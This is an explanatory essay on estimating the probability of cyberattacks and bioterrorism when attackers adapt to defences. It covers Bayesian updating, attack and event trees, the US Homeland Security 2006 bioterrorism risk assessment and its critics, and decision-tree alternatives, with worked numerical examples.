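# Estimating the Probability of Cyberattacks by Adversaries Who Adapt

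## Why past attacks are an incomplete guide to future ones

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from a computer system. Estimating its probability means putting a number on how likely someone is to attempt an attack, or succeed in one, against a given target within a given period. Companies use these numbers to decide what to spend on security, and insurers use them to set premiums. Many of the methods come from engineering, where analysts estimated the chances of accidents at nuclear power plants, such as a burst pipe in a reactor. Unlike the pipe, an attacker can study the target's defenses beforehand.

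An adaptive adversary is an attacker who learns about the defences and changes target, timing or method in response. In May 2015 the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a foundation based in Switzerland, held a workshop in Washington where researchers on terrorism and computer security compared how they dealt with such opponents. The resulting report, *Comparing Methods for Terrorism Risk Assessment with Methods in Cyber Security* (2015), starts from the observation that most older tools are of limited use here because they weren't designed for intelligent opponents. Attack counts describe what attackers did against the defences of the time, so anyone using them to estimate future attacks has to judge how much still applies.

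### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"Probability" has two meanings in this field. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* sets out the frequency interpretation, in which an event's probability is how often it occurs within a reference class, a defined group of comparable cases. Suppose 30 of a country's 1,000 hospitals suffered a ransomware attack last year, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The frequency is then 3%. Analysts call such a frequency, for a defined group over a defined period, a base rate.

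A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person or group believes something, given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers use such numbers to model states of opinion, and how they model learning as updating those numbers. An analyst can hold a subjective probability for an event that has never happened, such as an attack that blacks out a continent. Its frequency so far is zero, but few people would accept zero as a forecast.

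Predicting future attacks from the frequency of past ones requires further assumptions. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a NASA reference sheet, uses the example of land in a "100-year floodplain". If floods arrive at a constant rate of one per hundred years, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/100), or about 9.5%. This calculation is valid only if the rate stays constant throughout the decade and earlier floods don't affect later ones. The equivalent conditions for cyberattacks are more demanding. Attackers must keep roughly the same aims and tools, targets must stay about as well defended, and victims must keep noticing and reporting attacks at the same rate. Acting on the forecast must also leave the probability of an attack unchanged.

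The rate of natural hazards can change over time too. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites a study of earthquakes around the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where records going back to the year 840 showed that quakes of magnitude 8 or more had become more frequent. The estimated probability of an accident therefore depended on whether the analyst assumed a constant rate or a rising one. Analysts had nearly twelve centuries of earthquake records to detect this change, but computer networks have existed for only a few decades. Defenders also change their systems, and some participants at the IRGC workshop argued that one cannot rely on induction at all because a very small change to a system can create a very large vulnerability.

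Paté-Cornell uses the example of a die to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The roll of a fair die is uncertain but its odds are known, whereas the odds of a die that may be loaded are themselves uncertain. Statistics handle the first kind well but generally not the second, for which she recommends subjective (Bayesian) probabilities based on both past experience and expert opinion. An adaptive adversary is a harder case than either, because the adversary can change the odds from one attack to the next.

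### Splitting an attack into parts

When an event is too rare for analysts to estimate its probability from past cases, they can sometimes estimate the probabilities of its parts from data or judgment. Probabilistic risk analysis splits an accident or attack into steps, gives each a probability, and combines them into an overall risk. The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Paté-Cornell breaks a cyberattack into penetration of the system, navigation through it, extraction of information and use of that information. If an intruder has a 20% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of finding the valuable files once inside, and a 40% chance of copying them once found, the chance of a theft is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. The 50% and 40% apply only to intruders who have completed the earlier steps. An intruder skilled enough to get in is also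 more likely than the average intruder to find the files, so an analyst who multiplies the averages for all intruders will underestimate the risk.

The probabilities for the steps of an attack come from a mixture of data and expert judgment. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, uses a made-up drone as his example. To estimate the chance that one of its operators is a traitor, he starts from 83 confirmed cases of insiders passing out information between 1985 and 2017, in a US military and civilian workforce of two to three million. That gives roughly one in a million for any one person. He then assumes that nine in ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000, and with 200 operators he arrives at 0.002. Bryant classes this number as data-driven, but that is only partly true, because the assumption about uncaught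 spies increased it tenfold. Other steps have no data behind them. For example, an expert put the chance that an attacker takes over the ground station through its ordinary office network at 7%. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, acknowledged that some probabilities in their own model might rest on past frequencies, but most were the opinions of the best available experts.

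Bryant's calculation begins at the moment when the adversary has decided to attack. Whether the adversary will decide to is a question he leaves to intelligence specialists. A common measure of risk includes that decision as one of three terms, for which RAND, a US research organisation, gave careful definitions in a 2005 monograph on terrorism:

- Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period.
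- Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it takes place.
- Consequence is the expected amount of damage, given an attack that does some.

The expected damage over a period is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage a success would cause. If a company faces a 10% yearly chance of an attack on its payment system, the attack would succeed 30% of the time, and a success would cost $2 million, the expected damage is 0.1 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $60,000 a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $60 million has the same expected damage but might put the company out of business, so Paté-Cornell considers the average insufficient for a decision maker who fears large losses more than small ones.

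RAND judged threat to be probably the most uncertain of the terms. Engineers can study vulnerability by testing a wall or a login page, but threat depends on the goals and capabilities of people who hide both. Threat also depends on the defence, because attackers may move to another target or method after the defender has protected the first, which is called displacement. RAND's example is that terrorists might respond to new protection in New York by turning to less protected places. The IRGC report adds that they may also stay with the same target and use more dangerous methods.

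Estimates based on past attacks can overstate the benefit of a security measure if attackers adapt to it. Suppose a firm receives ten attacks a year by email and ten through its remote-login page, each with a 20% chance of success, so it expects four break-ins. New email filters then cut the chance of success by email to 5%. If the attackers carry on as before, the firm can expect 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5 break-ins. If they all switch to the login page, it can expect 20 × 0.2 = 4, the same as before the filters. An analyst who multiplies last year's threat by this year's vulnerability gets 2.5 in either case. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that weaknesses in methods based on this formula could undermine their use as a guide to spending. This was one of several criticisms in a long dispute over the use of probabilistic risk analysis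 for terrorism.

### What 25 quiet years can settle

Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine a prior belief with a record of events. If a certain type of catastrophic cyberattack occurs independently at a constant but unknown yearly rate, an analyst can express a belief about that rate as a Gamma distribution, a curve over possible rates defined by two numbers. These numbers act like an imaginary record, so Gamma(1, 10 years) carries the same weight as having seen one attack in ten years. Adams gives the updating rule, in which the analyst adds the number of attacks observed to the first number and the years of observation to the second. Dividing the first total by the second gives the new average estimate.

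Suppose two analysts disagree about the attack rate. The pessimist's prior is Gamma(1, 10 years), with a mean of 0.1 attacks a year, and the optimist's is Gamma(1, 100 years), with a mean of 0.01. Twenty-five years then pass without an attack.

| Usable record | Pessimist's mean rate | Optimist's mean rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/100 = 0.010 | 10 |
| 25 years, no attack | 1/35 ≈ 0.029 | 1/125 = 0.008 | 3.6 |
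| Last year only, no attack | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1/101 ≈ 0.010 | 9.2 |

The full 25-year record contains no attacks, yet it narrows the tenfold disagreement to 3.6-fold. The pessimist now sees a 22% chance of at least one attack in the coming decade, and the optimist a 7% chance. A plain count could not have narrowed the disagreement, because zero attacks in 25 years simply gives a rate of zero. Nor can the average time between attacks be computed, since, as *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data* points out for equipment that has not yet failed, that would mean dividing by zero.

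The last row of the table is for an analyst who believes attackers have changed so much that only the past year resembles the future. The disagreement is still ninefold, and the chances for the next decade are 48% and 9%. The analysts cannot determine from the record which row to use, because twenty-five quiet years look the same whether or not attackers acquired new tools and aims in the twenty-fourth.

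One attack during the 25 years would have doubled both means, to 2/35 and 2/125, and left their ratio unchanged. In this example the ratio depends only on the length of the usable record, which must reach 80 years before the ratio falls to two. No neutral starting belief avoids the problem. Adams lists a common "noninformative" choice, which amounts to adding half an event to the count. If no attacks are recorded, it yields 0.02 attacks a year from the 25-year record and 0.5 from the one-year record, which would imply a catastrophe every two years.

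Adaptation therefore shortens the usable record, so analysts must rely more on judgement. They can partly compensate by studying events that stopped short of catastrophe. Paté-Cornell puts great weight on near misses, several of which went unheeded before the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. For cyberattacks, a near miss would be an intruder whom defenders found inside a control system before any damage. Such cases are more common than disasters, but analysts can learn of them only if the victim notices the intrusion and is willing to disclose it.

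### Which attackers leave enough data

Data is scarcer for some kinds of attackers than for others. Discussion at the IRGC workshop drew on a classification by Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University. "Ankle biters" are novice hackers who look for anything they can break into, with no political or economic purpose. "Larcenists" want money, and most do not much care whose system they enter as long as they can sell or exploit what they find. Persistent and focused attackers, who range from people of modest skill to state cyberwarfare units, go after particular targets, such as Iranian centrifuges or a power grid's control system.

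Ankle biters and larcenists don't care whom they attack, so their attacks are frequent enough to count. The report considers it relatively safe to assume that they will attack every system they can reach. The threat term is therefore close to certainty, and what remains uncertain is how often they attack and how often they get in. A large organisation may log hundreds of such incidents a year. Suppose two analysts disagree tenfold, as before, but this time about malware infections, with one expecting 100 a year and the other 1,000. Both hold their views as loosely as the earlier pair, with a 1 as the first number of the Gamma distribution. After a year with 200 infections, their estimates are 199 and 201. A single month with 17 infections would already bring them to about 193 and 213. These attackers adapt too, but a new method soon produces its own record, so a defender who discards everything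 older than a month still has useful data.

Focused attackers choose from an almost endless list of possible targets, and any one target may go decades without being attacked. Their operations also differ so much that it is hard to say which past cases belong in the reference class. In an addendum to the workshop report, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Marshall Kuypers of Stanford concluded that standard probabilistic risk analysis can handle phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords), ransomware and malware infections. Persistent attackers, often states, may leave too little data for this, they wrote, so the analyst may have to model the attacker's choices.

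The groups are less distinct than this description implies. According to the IRGC report, advanced hackers tend to breach a new system first, and a growing range of attackers follows as the tools spread, so a method with no track record may later appear in counts of ordinary attacks. Lin's groups also have no clear link to the size of the harm, since a thief seeking a ransom can shut down a hospital. Participants disagreed about whether the necessary data were available even for common attacks. Some had obtained them from firms, while others had met firms that would not share them. The organisers thought both sides were probably right.

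### How to check a stated probability

If judgement has to fill the gap, there has to be a way to tell good judgement from bad. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance, about 20% should happen. Bryant reports that when untrained experts give ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, the ranges are usually much too narrow, but that after training, about 85% of people give 90% ranges that are right about 90% of the time. He also argues for using numbers, because a rating such as "moderate" for the chance of a successful attack can't be tested against outcomes.

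The Brier score reduces the comparison to one figure, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a security manager forecasts an 80% chance of a successful phishing attack this quarter and a 30% chance of an attack that takes down the company's website, and only the phishing attack happens. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. A forecast of 50% for both would have scored 0.25.

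Brier scores take a long time to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophic attack a 10% chance every year and another gives it 1%. In each year without an attack, the 1% forecaster scores better, even if 10% is the correct probability. If one attack occurs in ten years, as the 10% forecaster expected, their average scores are 0.090 and 0.098, where lower is better. Another quiet stretch could reverse that gap. Good calibration on questions that resolve within months is a reason to trust forecasters somewhat more, but it is only indirect evidence that their forecasts of a catastrophe are accurate.

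### The objection from intelligent adversaries

Some security specialists conclude that numerical risk estimates are not worth having. Chuvakin (2009), in *Donn Parker's "Risks of Risk-Based Security" Summarized*, quotes a 2007 column in which Parker blamed talk of risk for making it too easy for managers to accept vulnerabilities in exchange for other benefits. Parker thought spending against virus attacks was relatively easy to justify because those were "certainties", but he objected to putting figures on other, intangible risks. SC Media later reported similar doubts from the security specialist Adam Shostack and noted that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act uses the word "risk" 178 times in 112 pages.

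Jack Jones discusses the most general version of the argument in *Intelligent Adversaries*, a post for the FAIR Institute, which promotes quantitative methods in cyber risk. The argument is that intelligent adversaries know their targets' usual practices, learn from their own and others' failures, and invent new methods, so any estimate of what they will do is unreliable. On this view, defenders should follow established good practice or settle for ratings such as high, medium and low.

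Jones replies that these objections do not favour the alternatives. An adversary is just as intelligent when the defender writes "high" instead of a number, and attackers can read published best practice to learn what a defender who follows it exactly will do. Nor does the objection about unreliability rule out a quantitative estimate, which need not be precise. An analyst who is unsure how often attackers will strike a website can use a wider, flatter distribution and update it periodically as things change. If someone believes the situation is too fluid even for that, a verbal rating will do no better.

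This seems right as an answer to people who prefer verbal ratings, because a rating of "medium" is as vulnerable to a change of tactics as an estimate of 30%, and it is harder to prove wrong afterwards. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, takes much the same view and calls a qualitative assessment only an informed prior. It also argues that attackers would have to know the defenders' probabilities to pick whatever the defenders think unlikely. This argument is weaker, because an attacker doesn't need to see the estimates if he can see or probe the defences based on them.

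Jones's reply doesn't address how the attacker will respond to a defence. Suppose the firm with the email filters accepts that its estimate of 20 attacks a year could be anywhere from 5 to 80. Across that range, the filters prevent 37.5% of break-ins if the attackers don't change their methods, and none if they all move to the login page. The value of the filters depends on which happens, and the firm can't learn that by widening or flattening the distribution. It can learn it from periodic updating, but only after buying the filters. That may be tolerable with larcenists, since a few months of incidents will show where they went, but the first new data point from a focused attacker may be the catastrophe itself. To choose between two defences beforehand, the firm needs a separate probability of attack under each, which requires some view of what the attacker wants and knows.

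## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

In 2004 a presidential directive charged the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with assessing biological threats every two years. There had been too few bioterrorist attacks to estimate probabilities from past cases, so for its first assessment, completed in 2006, DHS used probabilistic risk analysis of the kind that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. It also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the council's committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Critics and defenders then argued for several years about whether experts can usefully estimate the probability of what an opponent who watches the defences will choose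 to do. Anyone estimating the threat from focused cyberattackers, who also leave few past cases, has to answer the same question.

### A tree of chance events

An event tree starts from a single event and branches at each stage into the possible outcomes. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities on its branches.

The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes each of the 17 stages in the DHS tree. At 12 of them the terrorists choose the outcome, for example the type of target. At the other five the authorities may detect or stop the attack. With four possible attack frequencies, eight types of target and 28 biological agents, the first three stages alone allow 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 paths, and the whole tree could have more than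 a billion. Many paths end early because the attack fails or the authorities intervene. The analysts also solved the tree separately for each agent, and the largest of these trees had 192,928 scenarios.

The analysts treated the terrorists' choices as chance events, just as a reactor analyst treats a valve that may stick. If the experts thought a group would pick one type of target 70% of the time and another 30%, the analysts assigned those probabilities to the two branches. The experts had to supply thousands of these probabilities, each conditional on earlier stages, and give a range around each to express their uncertainty. For every agent, a computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and calculated the expected deaths for each set.

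A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion, given the agent, and would kill tens of thousands of people. At 20,000 deaths, it would add 0.000002 to the expected death toll. The analysts summed over all scenarios to get each agent's risk, then divided every result by the combined risk of all 28 agents so that the averages added up to 1. The main product was a chart that ranked the agents by their share of the combined risk.

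According to the committee, the documents indicated that most of the experts worked for Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the model. DHS, however, said it had obtained the probabilities of terrorist choices from analysts in the intelligence community.

### The committee's objections

The committee's main objection was that the assessment used experts' probabilities for the terrorists' choices as inputs. For decisions this complex, it wrote, the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted analysts to work out what the terrorists would do from what they want, what they can afford and what they can see of the defences. Otherwise each expert has to do that whole analysis mentally before giving a figure, and the committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so. As an example, it said that if a discovery completely changed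 the estimated effects of one biological agent, the estimated deaths would change, but the terrorists in the model would still choose that agent exactly as often as before.

Critics also objected to dividing each agent's risk by the total risk, which DHS called normalisation. Suppose three agents account for 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths. The normalised chart shows 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection then cuts deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the chart stays the same, so an official using it to decide whether to pay for the detectors would see no benefit.

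The committee also found mathematical errors, including one in the treatment of repeated attacks. If each further attack gets past the authorities with probability λ, a first success leads to an average of 1/(1 − λ) successful attacks, counting the first, or 10 when λ is 0.9. For the same λ, the formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and Battelle's proposed correction gave 91. The committee doubted that any such formula was useful, because the United States would change its defences after a first attack, as it did after 11 September 2001, and the old probabilities would no longer apply.

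Finally, the committee thought the experts' ranges were an unnecessary complication, because an expert who considers 10% and 30% equally likely contributes the same expected deaths as one who says 20%. DHS replied that without the ranges its leaders would have taken the ranking of agents as firm. Both were right, since an average is enough to calculate expected deaths, but the ranges show how easily two agents could swap places in the ranking.

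### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the committee's report. It accepted only one of the mathematical errors, in the formula for repeated attacks, and said that this had no effect on the published results because they were normalised. That is correct if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor, since the factor then cancels. But normalisation would also hide a real change in risk that affected every agent in the same proportion, which is a weakness of the method. DHS said that its customers at the White House had asked for relative risks, and that the analysts could easily remove the normalisation.

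In response to the main objection, DHS said that the intelligence analysts had discussed what terrorists want and how they make decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. A committee member had agreed at a meeting in 2007 that this was possible. DHS added that it had also run a simpler decision analysis alongside the event tree, and that this confirmed 75% to 80% of the prioritisation.

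This argument is reasonable as long as the defences don't change. An analyst who has studied a group for years may well be able to estimate a 70% probability that it would choose a particular type of target. But that estimate applies only to the defences in place when the analyst made it. If DHS uses the result to protect that type of target, it needs a new estimate, which the tree cannot produce.

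DHS had a stronger argument against the committee's alternatives. Two of the models it proposed assume that terrorists choose whatever will do the most damage, which requires them to know which early choices lead to the worst outcome. DHS pointed out that the US government could not always predict this itself, even after a decade of building computer models to do so. A realistic model would need to use the damage that terrorists expect to cause, which may be quite different from the damage they would cause. Intelligence agencies, which already had trouble tracking what terrorists did, would have to estimate those expectations.

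To support its reply, DHS attached a note by two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had reviewed the literature and polled other specialists. They later defended the method in the journal *Risk Analysis* with three co-authors, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. Ezell and colleagues (2010) argued that all probabilities are conditional on "our current state of knowledge". A geologist's probability of an earthquake and an analyst's probability of an attack each reflect what the person estimating it knows, and someone better informed would give a different number. They saw "no fundamental difference" between the two cases, and on this view a terrorist's ability to plan is one more fact for the analyst to take into account.

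### When the attacker responds to the estimate

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that terrorism risk differs fundamentally from risk in natural and engineered systems. Gerald Brown had served on the review committee, and Tony Cox had criticized the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula. They used small invented examples to make their case.

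In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He carries out the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too unlikely to succeed. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks that the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero, whichever attacks they had put at the top.

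Another attacker has little idea which attacks would work, so he trusts the defender's experts and attempts whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed. This time the ranking is self-fulfilling. It correctly predicts which attack he attempts, but it would have done so even if the experts had ordered the attacks at random.

Both examples depend on the attacker knowing the ranking, and DHS classified its results. An attacker can infer something about a ranking from what the defender buys, but is unlikely to learn the exact order that these two rules require. The examples also don't rule out a correct forecast. A defender who knew that the attacker always takes the third attack on the list could predict the attack with certainty, as long as he kept the prediction secret and didn't change the list. The forecast becomes impossible only when he has to publish it or visibly act on it.

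Even without a leak, an attacker can check every day how likely an attack would be to succeed, and act only when the probability reaches a threshold. Suppose this probability changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A security team that tests its defences on random days will measure an average vulnerability of 50%. An attacker with a threshold of 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One with a threshold of 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it is made, so the team's 50% is wrong for both attackers, and testing on more random days won't correct it. An intruder who waits for a newly announced software flaw that the target hasn't yet repaired is using this kind of patience.

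Records of real attacks can mislead in a similar way, because attackers have already decided who will attempt what. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks by two methods:

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

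The defender sees only the bottom row of the table and can strengthen the defences against only one method. He chooses method 1 because it looks four times as dangerous, and he expects any attackers who switch to method 2 to fail nine times out of ten. But method 2 works about twice as often as method 1 for both elite and ordinary attackers. Method 1 has a higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If everyone switched to method 2 and the success rates in the table held, 49% of attacks would succeed, up from 29% before the defences were strengthened.

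The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, however, and the elite attackers may have saved method 2 for days when conditions were unusually good. If so, their success rate would fall once they used method 2 for every attack. The defender can't tell from his totals whether they did this. A firm that installs email filters has the same problem, since the attackers who move to its login page may be more skilled than those who were already trying it.

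### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker does not need to know about the defender's analysis. He can choose between two plans, A and B, which might be attacks on two port cities. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city would kill a million people. The defender can defend one city heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which reduces them to 200,000 in either city. The attacker cares only about success, so he chooses the plan that is more likely to work.

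If the attacker has only these figures, he will choose B, so the defender should put the whole budget there. Expected deaths are then 60,000 (0.6 × 100,000), compared with 120,000 (0.6 × 200,000) if the defender splits the budget.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The two defences save the following numbers of lives, on average, compared with no defence:

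- Defending only B saves 900,000 lives whenever the attacker uses B, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives whichever attack succeeds, so it saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000.

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although the defender's own knowledge of the two plans is the same as before. The best defence changed because of something the attacker will learn later. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and uses A if both would work. The full set of results, worked out from their figures, is:

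| What the attacker can find out | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths, defending A | Expected deaths, defending B | Expected deaths, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox write in one sentence that the possible probabilities of attack A are 0.3, 0.4 and 1, but the correct values are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, as in their own list.

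Research matters to the defender only if it can change the attacker's choice. If research moved B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the better plan in every case and the first row would still apply.

Even an analyst who knew the attack probabilities in the second row could get the wrong answer by multiplying them by the original chances of success. For B, that gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 360,000 expected deaths without defences. The true figure is 600,000, because this attacker tries B only when he knows it will work. Threat and vulnerability both depend on what he finds out, so the analyst can't estimate them separately and multiply the results.

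In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can test both plans has a 72% chance of carrying out a successful attack, compared with 60% for an attacker who knows nothing. For a defender who has put the whole budget into B, this is the worst row in the table. Brown and Cox say it is where the defender's risk is lowest, because the attacker stays at home 28% of the time, having learned that neither plan will work. Their numbers don't support that conclusion, because every attempt he does make succeeds, which more than offsets the smaller number of attempts.

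### Preparing for the worst case

A defender usually won't know which row of the table applies. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for all the attack probabilities consistent with what he does know. They recommend robust optimisation, which doesn't require him to say how likely each row is. He finds the worst result each defence could have anywhere in the set, then chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are 612,000 deaths for defending A, 342,000 for defending B and 144,000 for splitting, so he should split.

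If the attacker can in fact learn nothing, however, splitting leads to 120,000 expected deaths, compared with 60,000 from defending B. The better choice depends on how likely the attacker is to learn something. If the first two rows are the only possibilities, splitting leads to fewer expected deaths only when the attacker has more than a 62.5% chance of being able to test B. If the first and third rows are the only possibilities, the threshold is about 23%. A defender with good reason to think that such tests are nearly impossible should therefore defend B, although robust optimisation would lead him to split.

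Robust optimisation also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which possibilities to include in the set. If the defender leaves out the third row, defending B seems to have a worst case of 180,000 deaths. If he adds far-fetched possibilities, he will spend money guarding against them. The method makes most sense when the defender has no idea how likely each possibility is and could not bear the worst result.

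Brown and Cox write that a defender can model what the attacker may learn, and they criticise DHS for skipping that step by asking experts directly for the attacker's choice. Their criticism is narrower than their title suggests, because they do not object to using expert judgements of probability as such.

### Turning chance events into decisions

Gregory Parnell, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point who had chaired the review committee, proposed a way to account for attackers who adapt to defenses. He and his colleagues Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley published a model for bioterrorism in *Risk Analysis* in January 2010. In the model, the defender chooses what to invest in, the attacker sees the investments and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage using the investments already made.

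The committee had recommended the same approach, and the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management* explains how to convert the DHS event tree. The main change is to replace each chance event that represents a terrorist's choice with a decision, at which the terrorist takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Events that the terrorist doesn't control, such as whether the authorities detect the attack, keep their probabilities. The analyst solves the tree backwards from the last decision, so that each side's earlier choices account for how the other will respond.

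A small example with invented numbers shows how the results differ from those of an event tree. There are three possible attacks, and experts have given a probability for each:

| Attack | Experts' probability | Expected deaths if attempted | Contribution in the event tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 300 | 180 |
| Y | 0.3 | 500 | 150 |
| Z | 0.1 | 800 | 80 |

The event tree gives a total of 410 expected deaths and ranks X as the greatest risk. In the decision tree, the attacker chooses Z, so the total is 800 and the ranking is reversed. Suppose the defender can halve the deaths from one attack. According to the event tree, the defender should protect against X, which would reduce the total to 320. According to the decision tree, this would achieve nothing because the attacker would still choose Z. Protecting against Z would cut its deaths to 400, so the attacker would switch to Y and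 cause 500.

In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell stressed that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total. The underestimate follows from arithmetic if the attacker maximises damage, because an average over several attacks can't exceed the worst of them.

The committee admitted that its approach was very conservative, since the defender prepares for the worst possible attack, but said this is "what good management does". It also argued that if terrorists turn out to have some other aim, the defender will only do better than expected. That is true of the death toll, since in the example no attacker can cause more than 500 deaths once the defender has protected against Z. But the defender may still have chosen badly. If the experts' probabilities were right and stayed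 the same after the investment, protecting against Z would leave 370 expected deaths, while protecting against X would leave 320.

DHS's objection about what terrorists know applies here too. If the attackers wrongly believe that X would kill 1,000 people, they will choose X, and a defender who has prepared for Z will have wasted money. An analyst could replace the true figures in the tree with the attackers' beliefs, but would be unsure what those beliefs are. Representing that uncertainty with a probability distribution leads to adversarial risk analysis, which combines a model of the attacker's choice with the subjective probabilities that DHS was defending.

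### The 9/11 analogy

Five members of the committee took their case to a wider audience in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as a weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

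This is less convincing than the committee's other arguments. Any attack described in enough detail has a small probability, but an event tree adds up all the scenarios. If an analyst splits one plot into a hundred variants, each looks negligible, but the sum doesn't change. Officials would have gone wrong either by looking at the scenarios one at a time or by relying on expert probabilities that were too low. Both kinds of tree omit attacks that nobody thinks of, so a decision tree would have pointed to the World Trade Center only if somebody had included hijacked aircraft among the attacker's options and estimated the damage correctly.

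### Which arguments hold up

Ezell and colleagues were right that an analyst can hold a probability for an attacker's choice in the same sense as for an earthquake. The committee did not really dispute this, and wrote that probability theory suited the task and that DHS needed no alternative. Brown and Cox's two-plan example can even be solved as Ezell and colleagues would want. A defender who knows that the attacker can test B should assign a probability of 0.4 to attack A and 0.6 to attack B. If he also works out how often each attack will succeed, he will choose the right defence.

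They were wrong that this leaves no fundamental difference. A geologist can use one earthquake probability to compare ten bridge designs, because the design doesn't affect the chance of an earthquake. A security analyst comparing ten defences needs a separate probability of attack for each, as the firm with the email filters did. The 2006 assessment had only one set of probabilities, so DHS could use it to describe the risk under existing defences but not to choose new ones, even though the White House had ordered it in order to guide investment. The critics are right on this point even if terrorists are not brilliant planners, as long as they sometimes notice a defence and go elsewhere.

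The critics' alternative has less support. It replaces judgements about the attacker's choices with judgements about the attacker's aims, knowledge and resources, which are also uncertain. The critics removed most of that uncertainty by assuming an attacker who maximises damage. According to an appendix to the National Research Council report, the 2006 assessment was descriptive, whereas the committee's optimisation model was meant to recommend investments. That is a fair defence of the model as a planning tool, but it means that the model does not estimate how likely an attack is. An insurer setting a premium, or a company deciding whether to spend on security at all, needs to know how likely the worst case is as well as how bad it would be. The committee also conceded that perhaps none of its proposed models would be adequate alone.

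There had been so few bioterrorist attacks that neither side could point to outcomes, and they could compare their methods only by reasoning about them. Brown and Cox objected that no one had established that experts' judgements, fed into this kind of analysis, predict terrorism risks. This is a serious objection to the DHS method, but the decision tree had no record of successful predictions either. The appendix cites more than a hundred studies of infrastructure by military officers and academics as validation of the optimisation approach, but those studies looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and did not forecast whether anyone would exploit them.

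### What changed afterwards

DHS adopted the recommendations that did not change its basic approach. For the 2008 assessment, it corrected the formula for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and effects on agriculture. It continued to use relative risks but calculated them by a slightly different method, which a committee member had helped develop. It also said it had budgeted for work on decision-analysis models in fiscal year 2009. Parnell and colleagues replied that none of the changes in the 2008 version would have altered the committee's findings.

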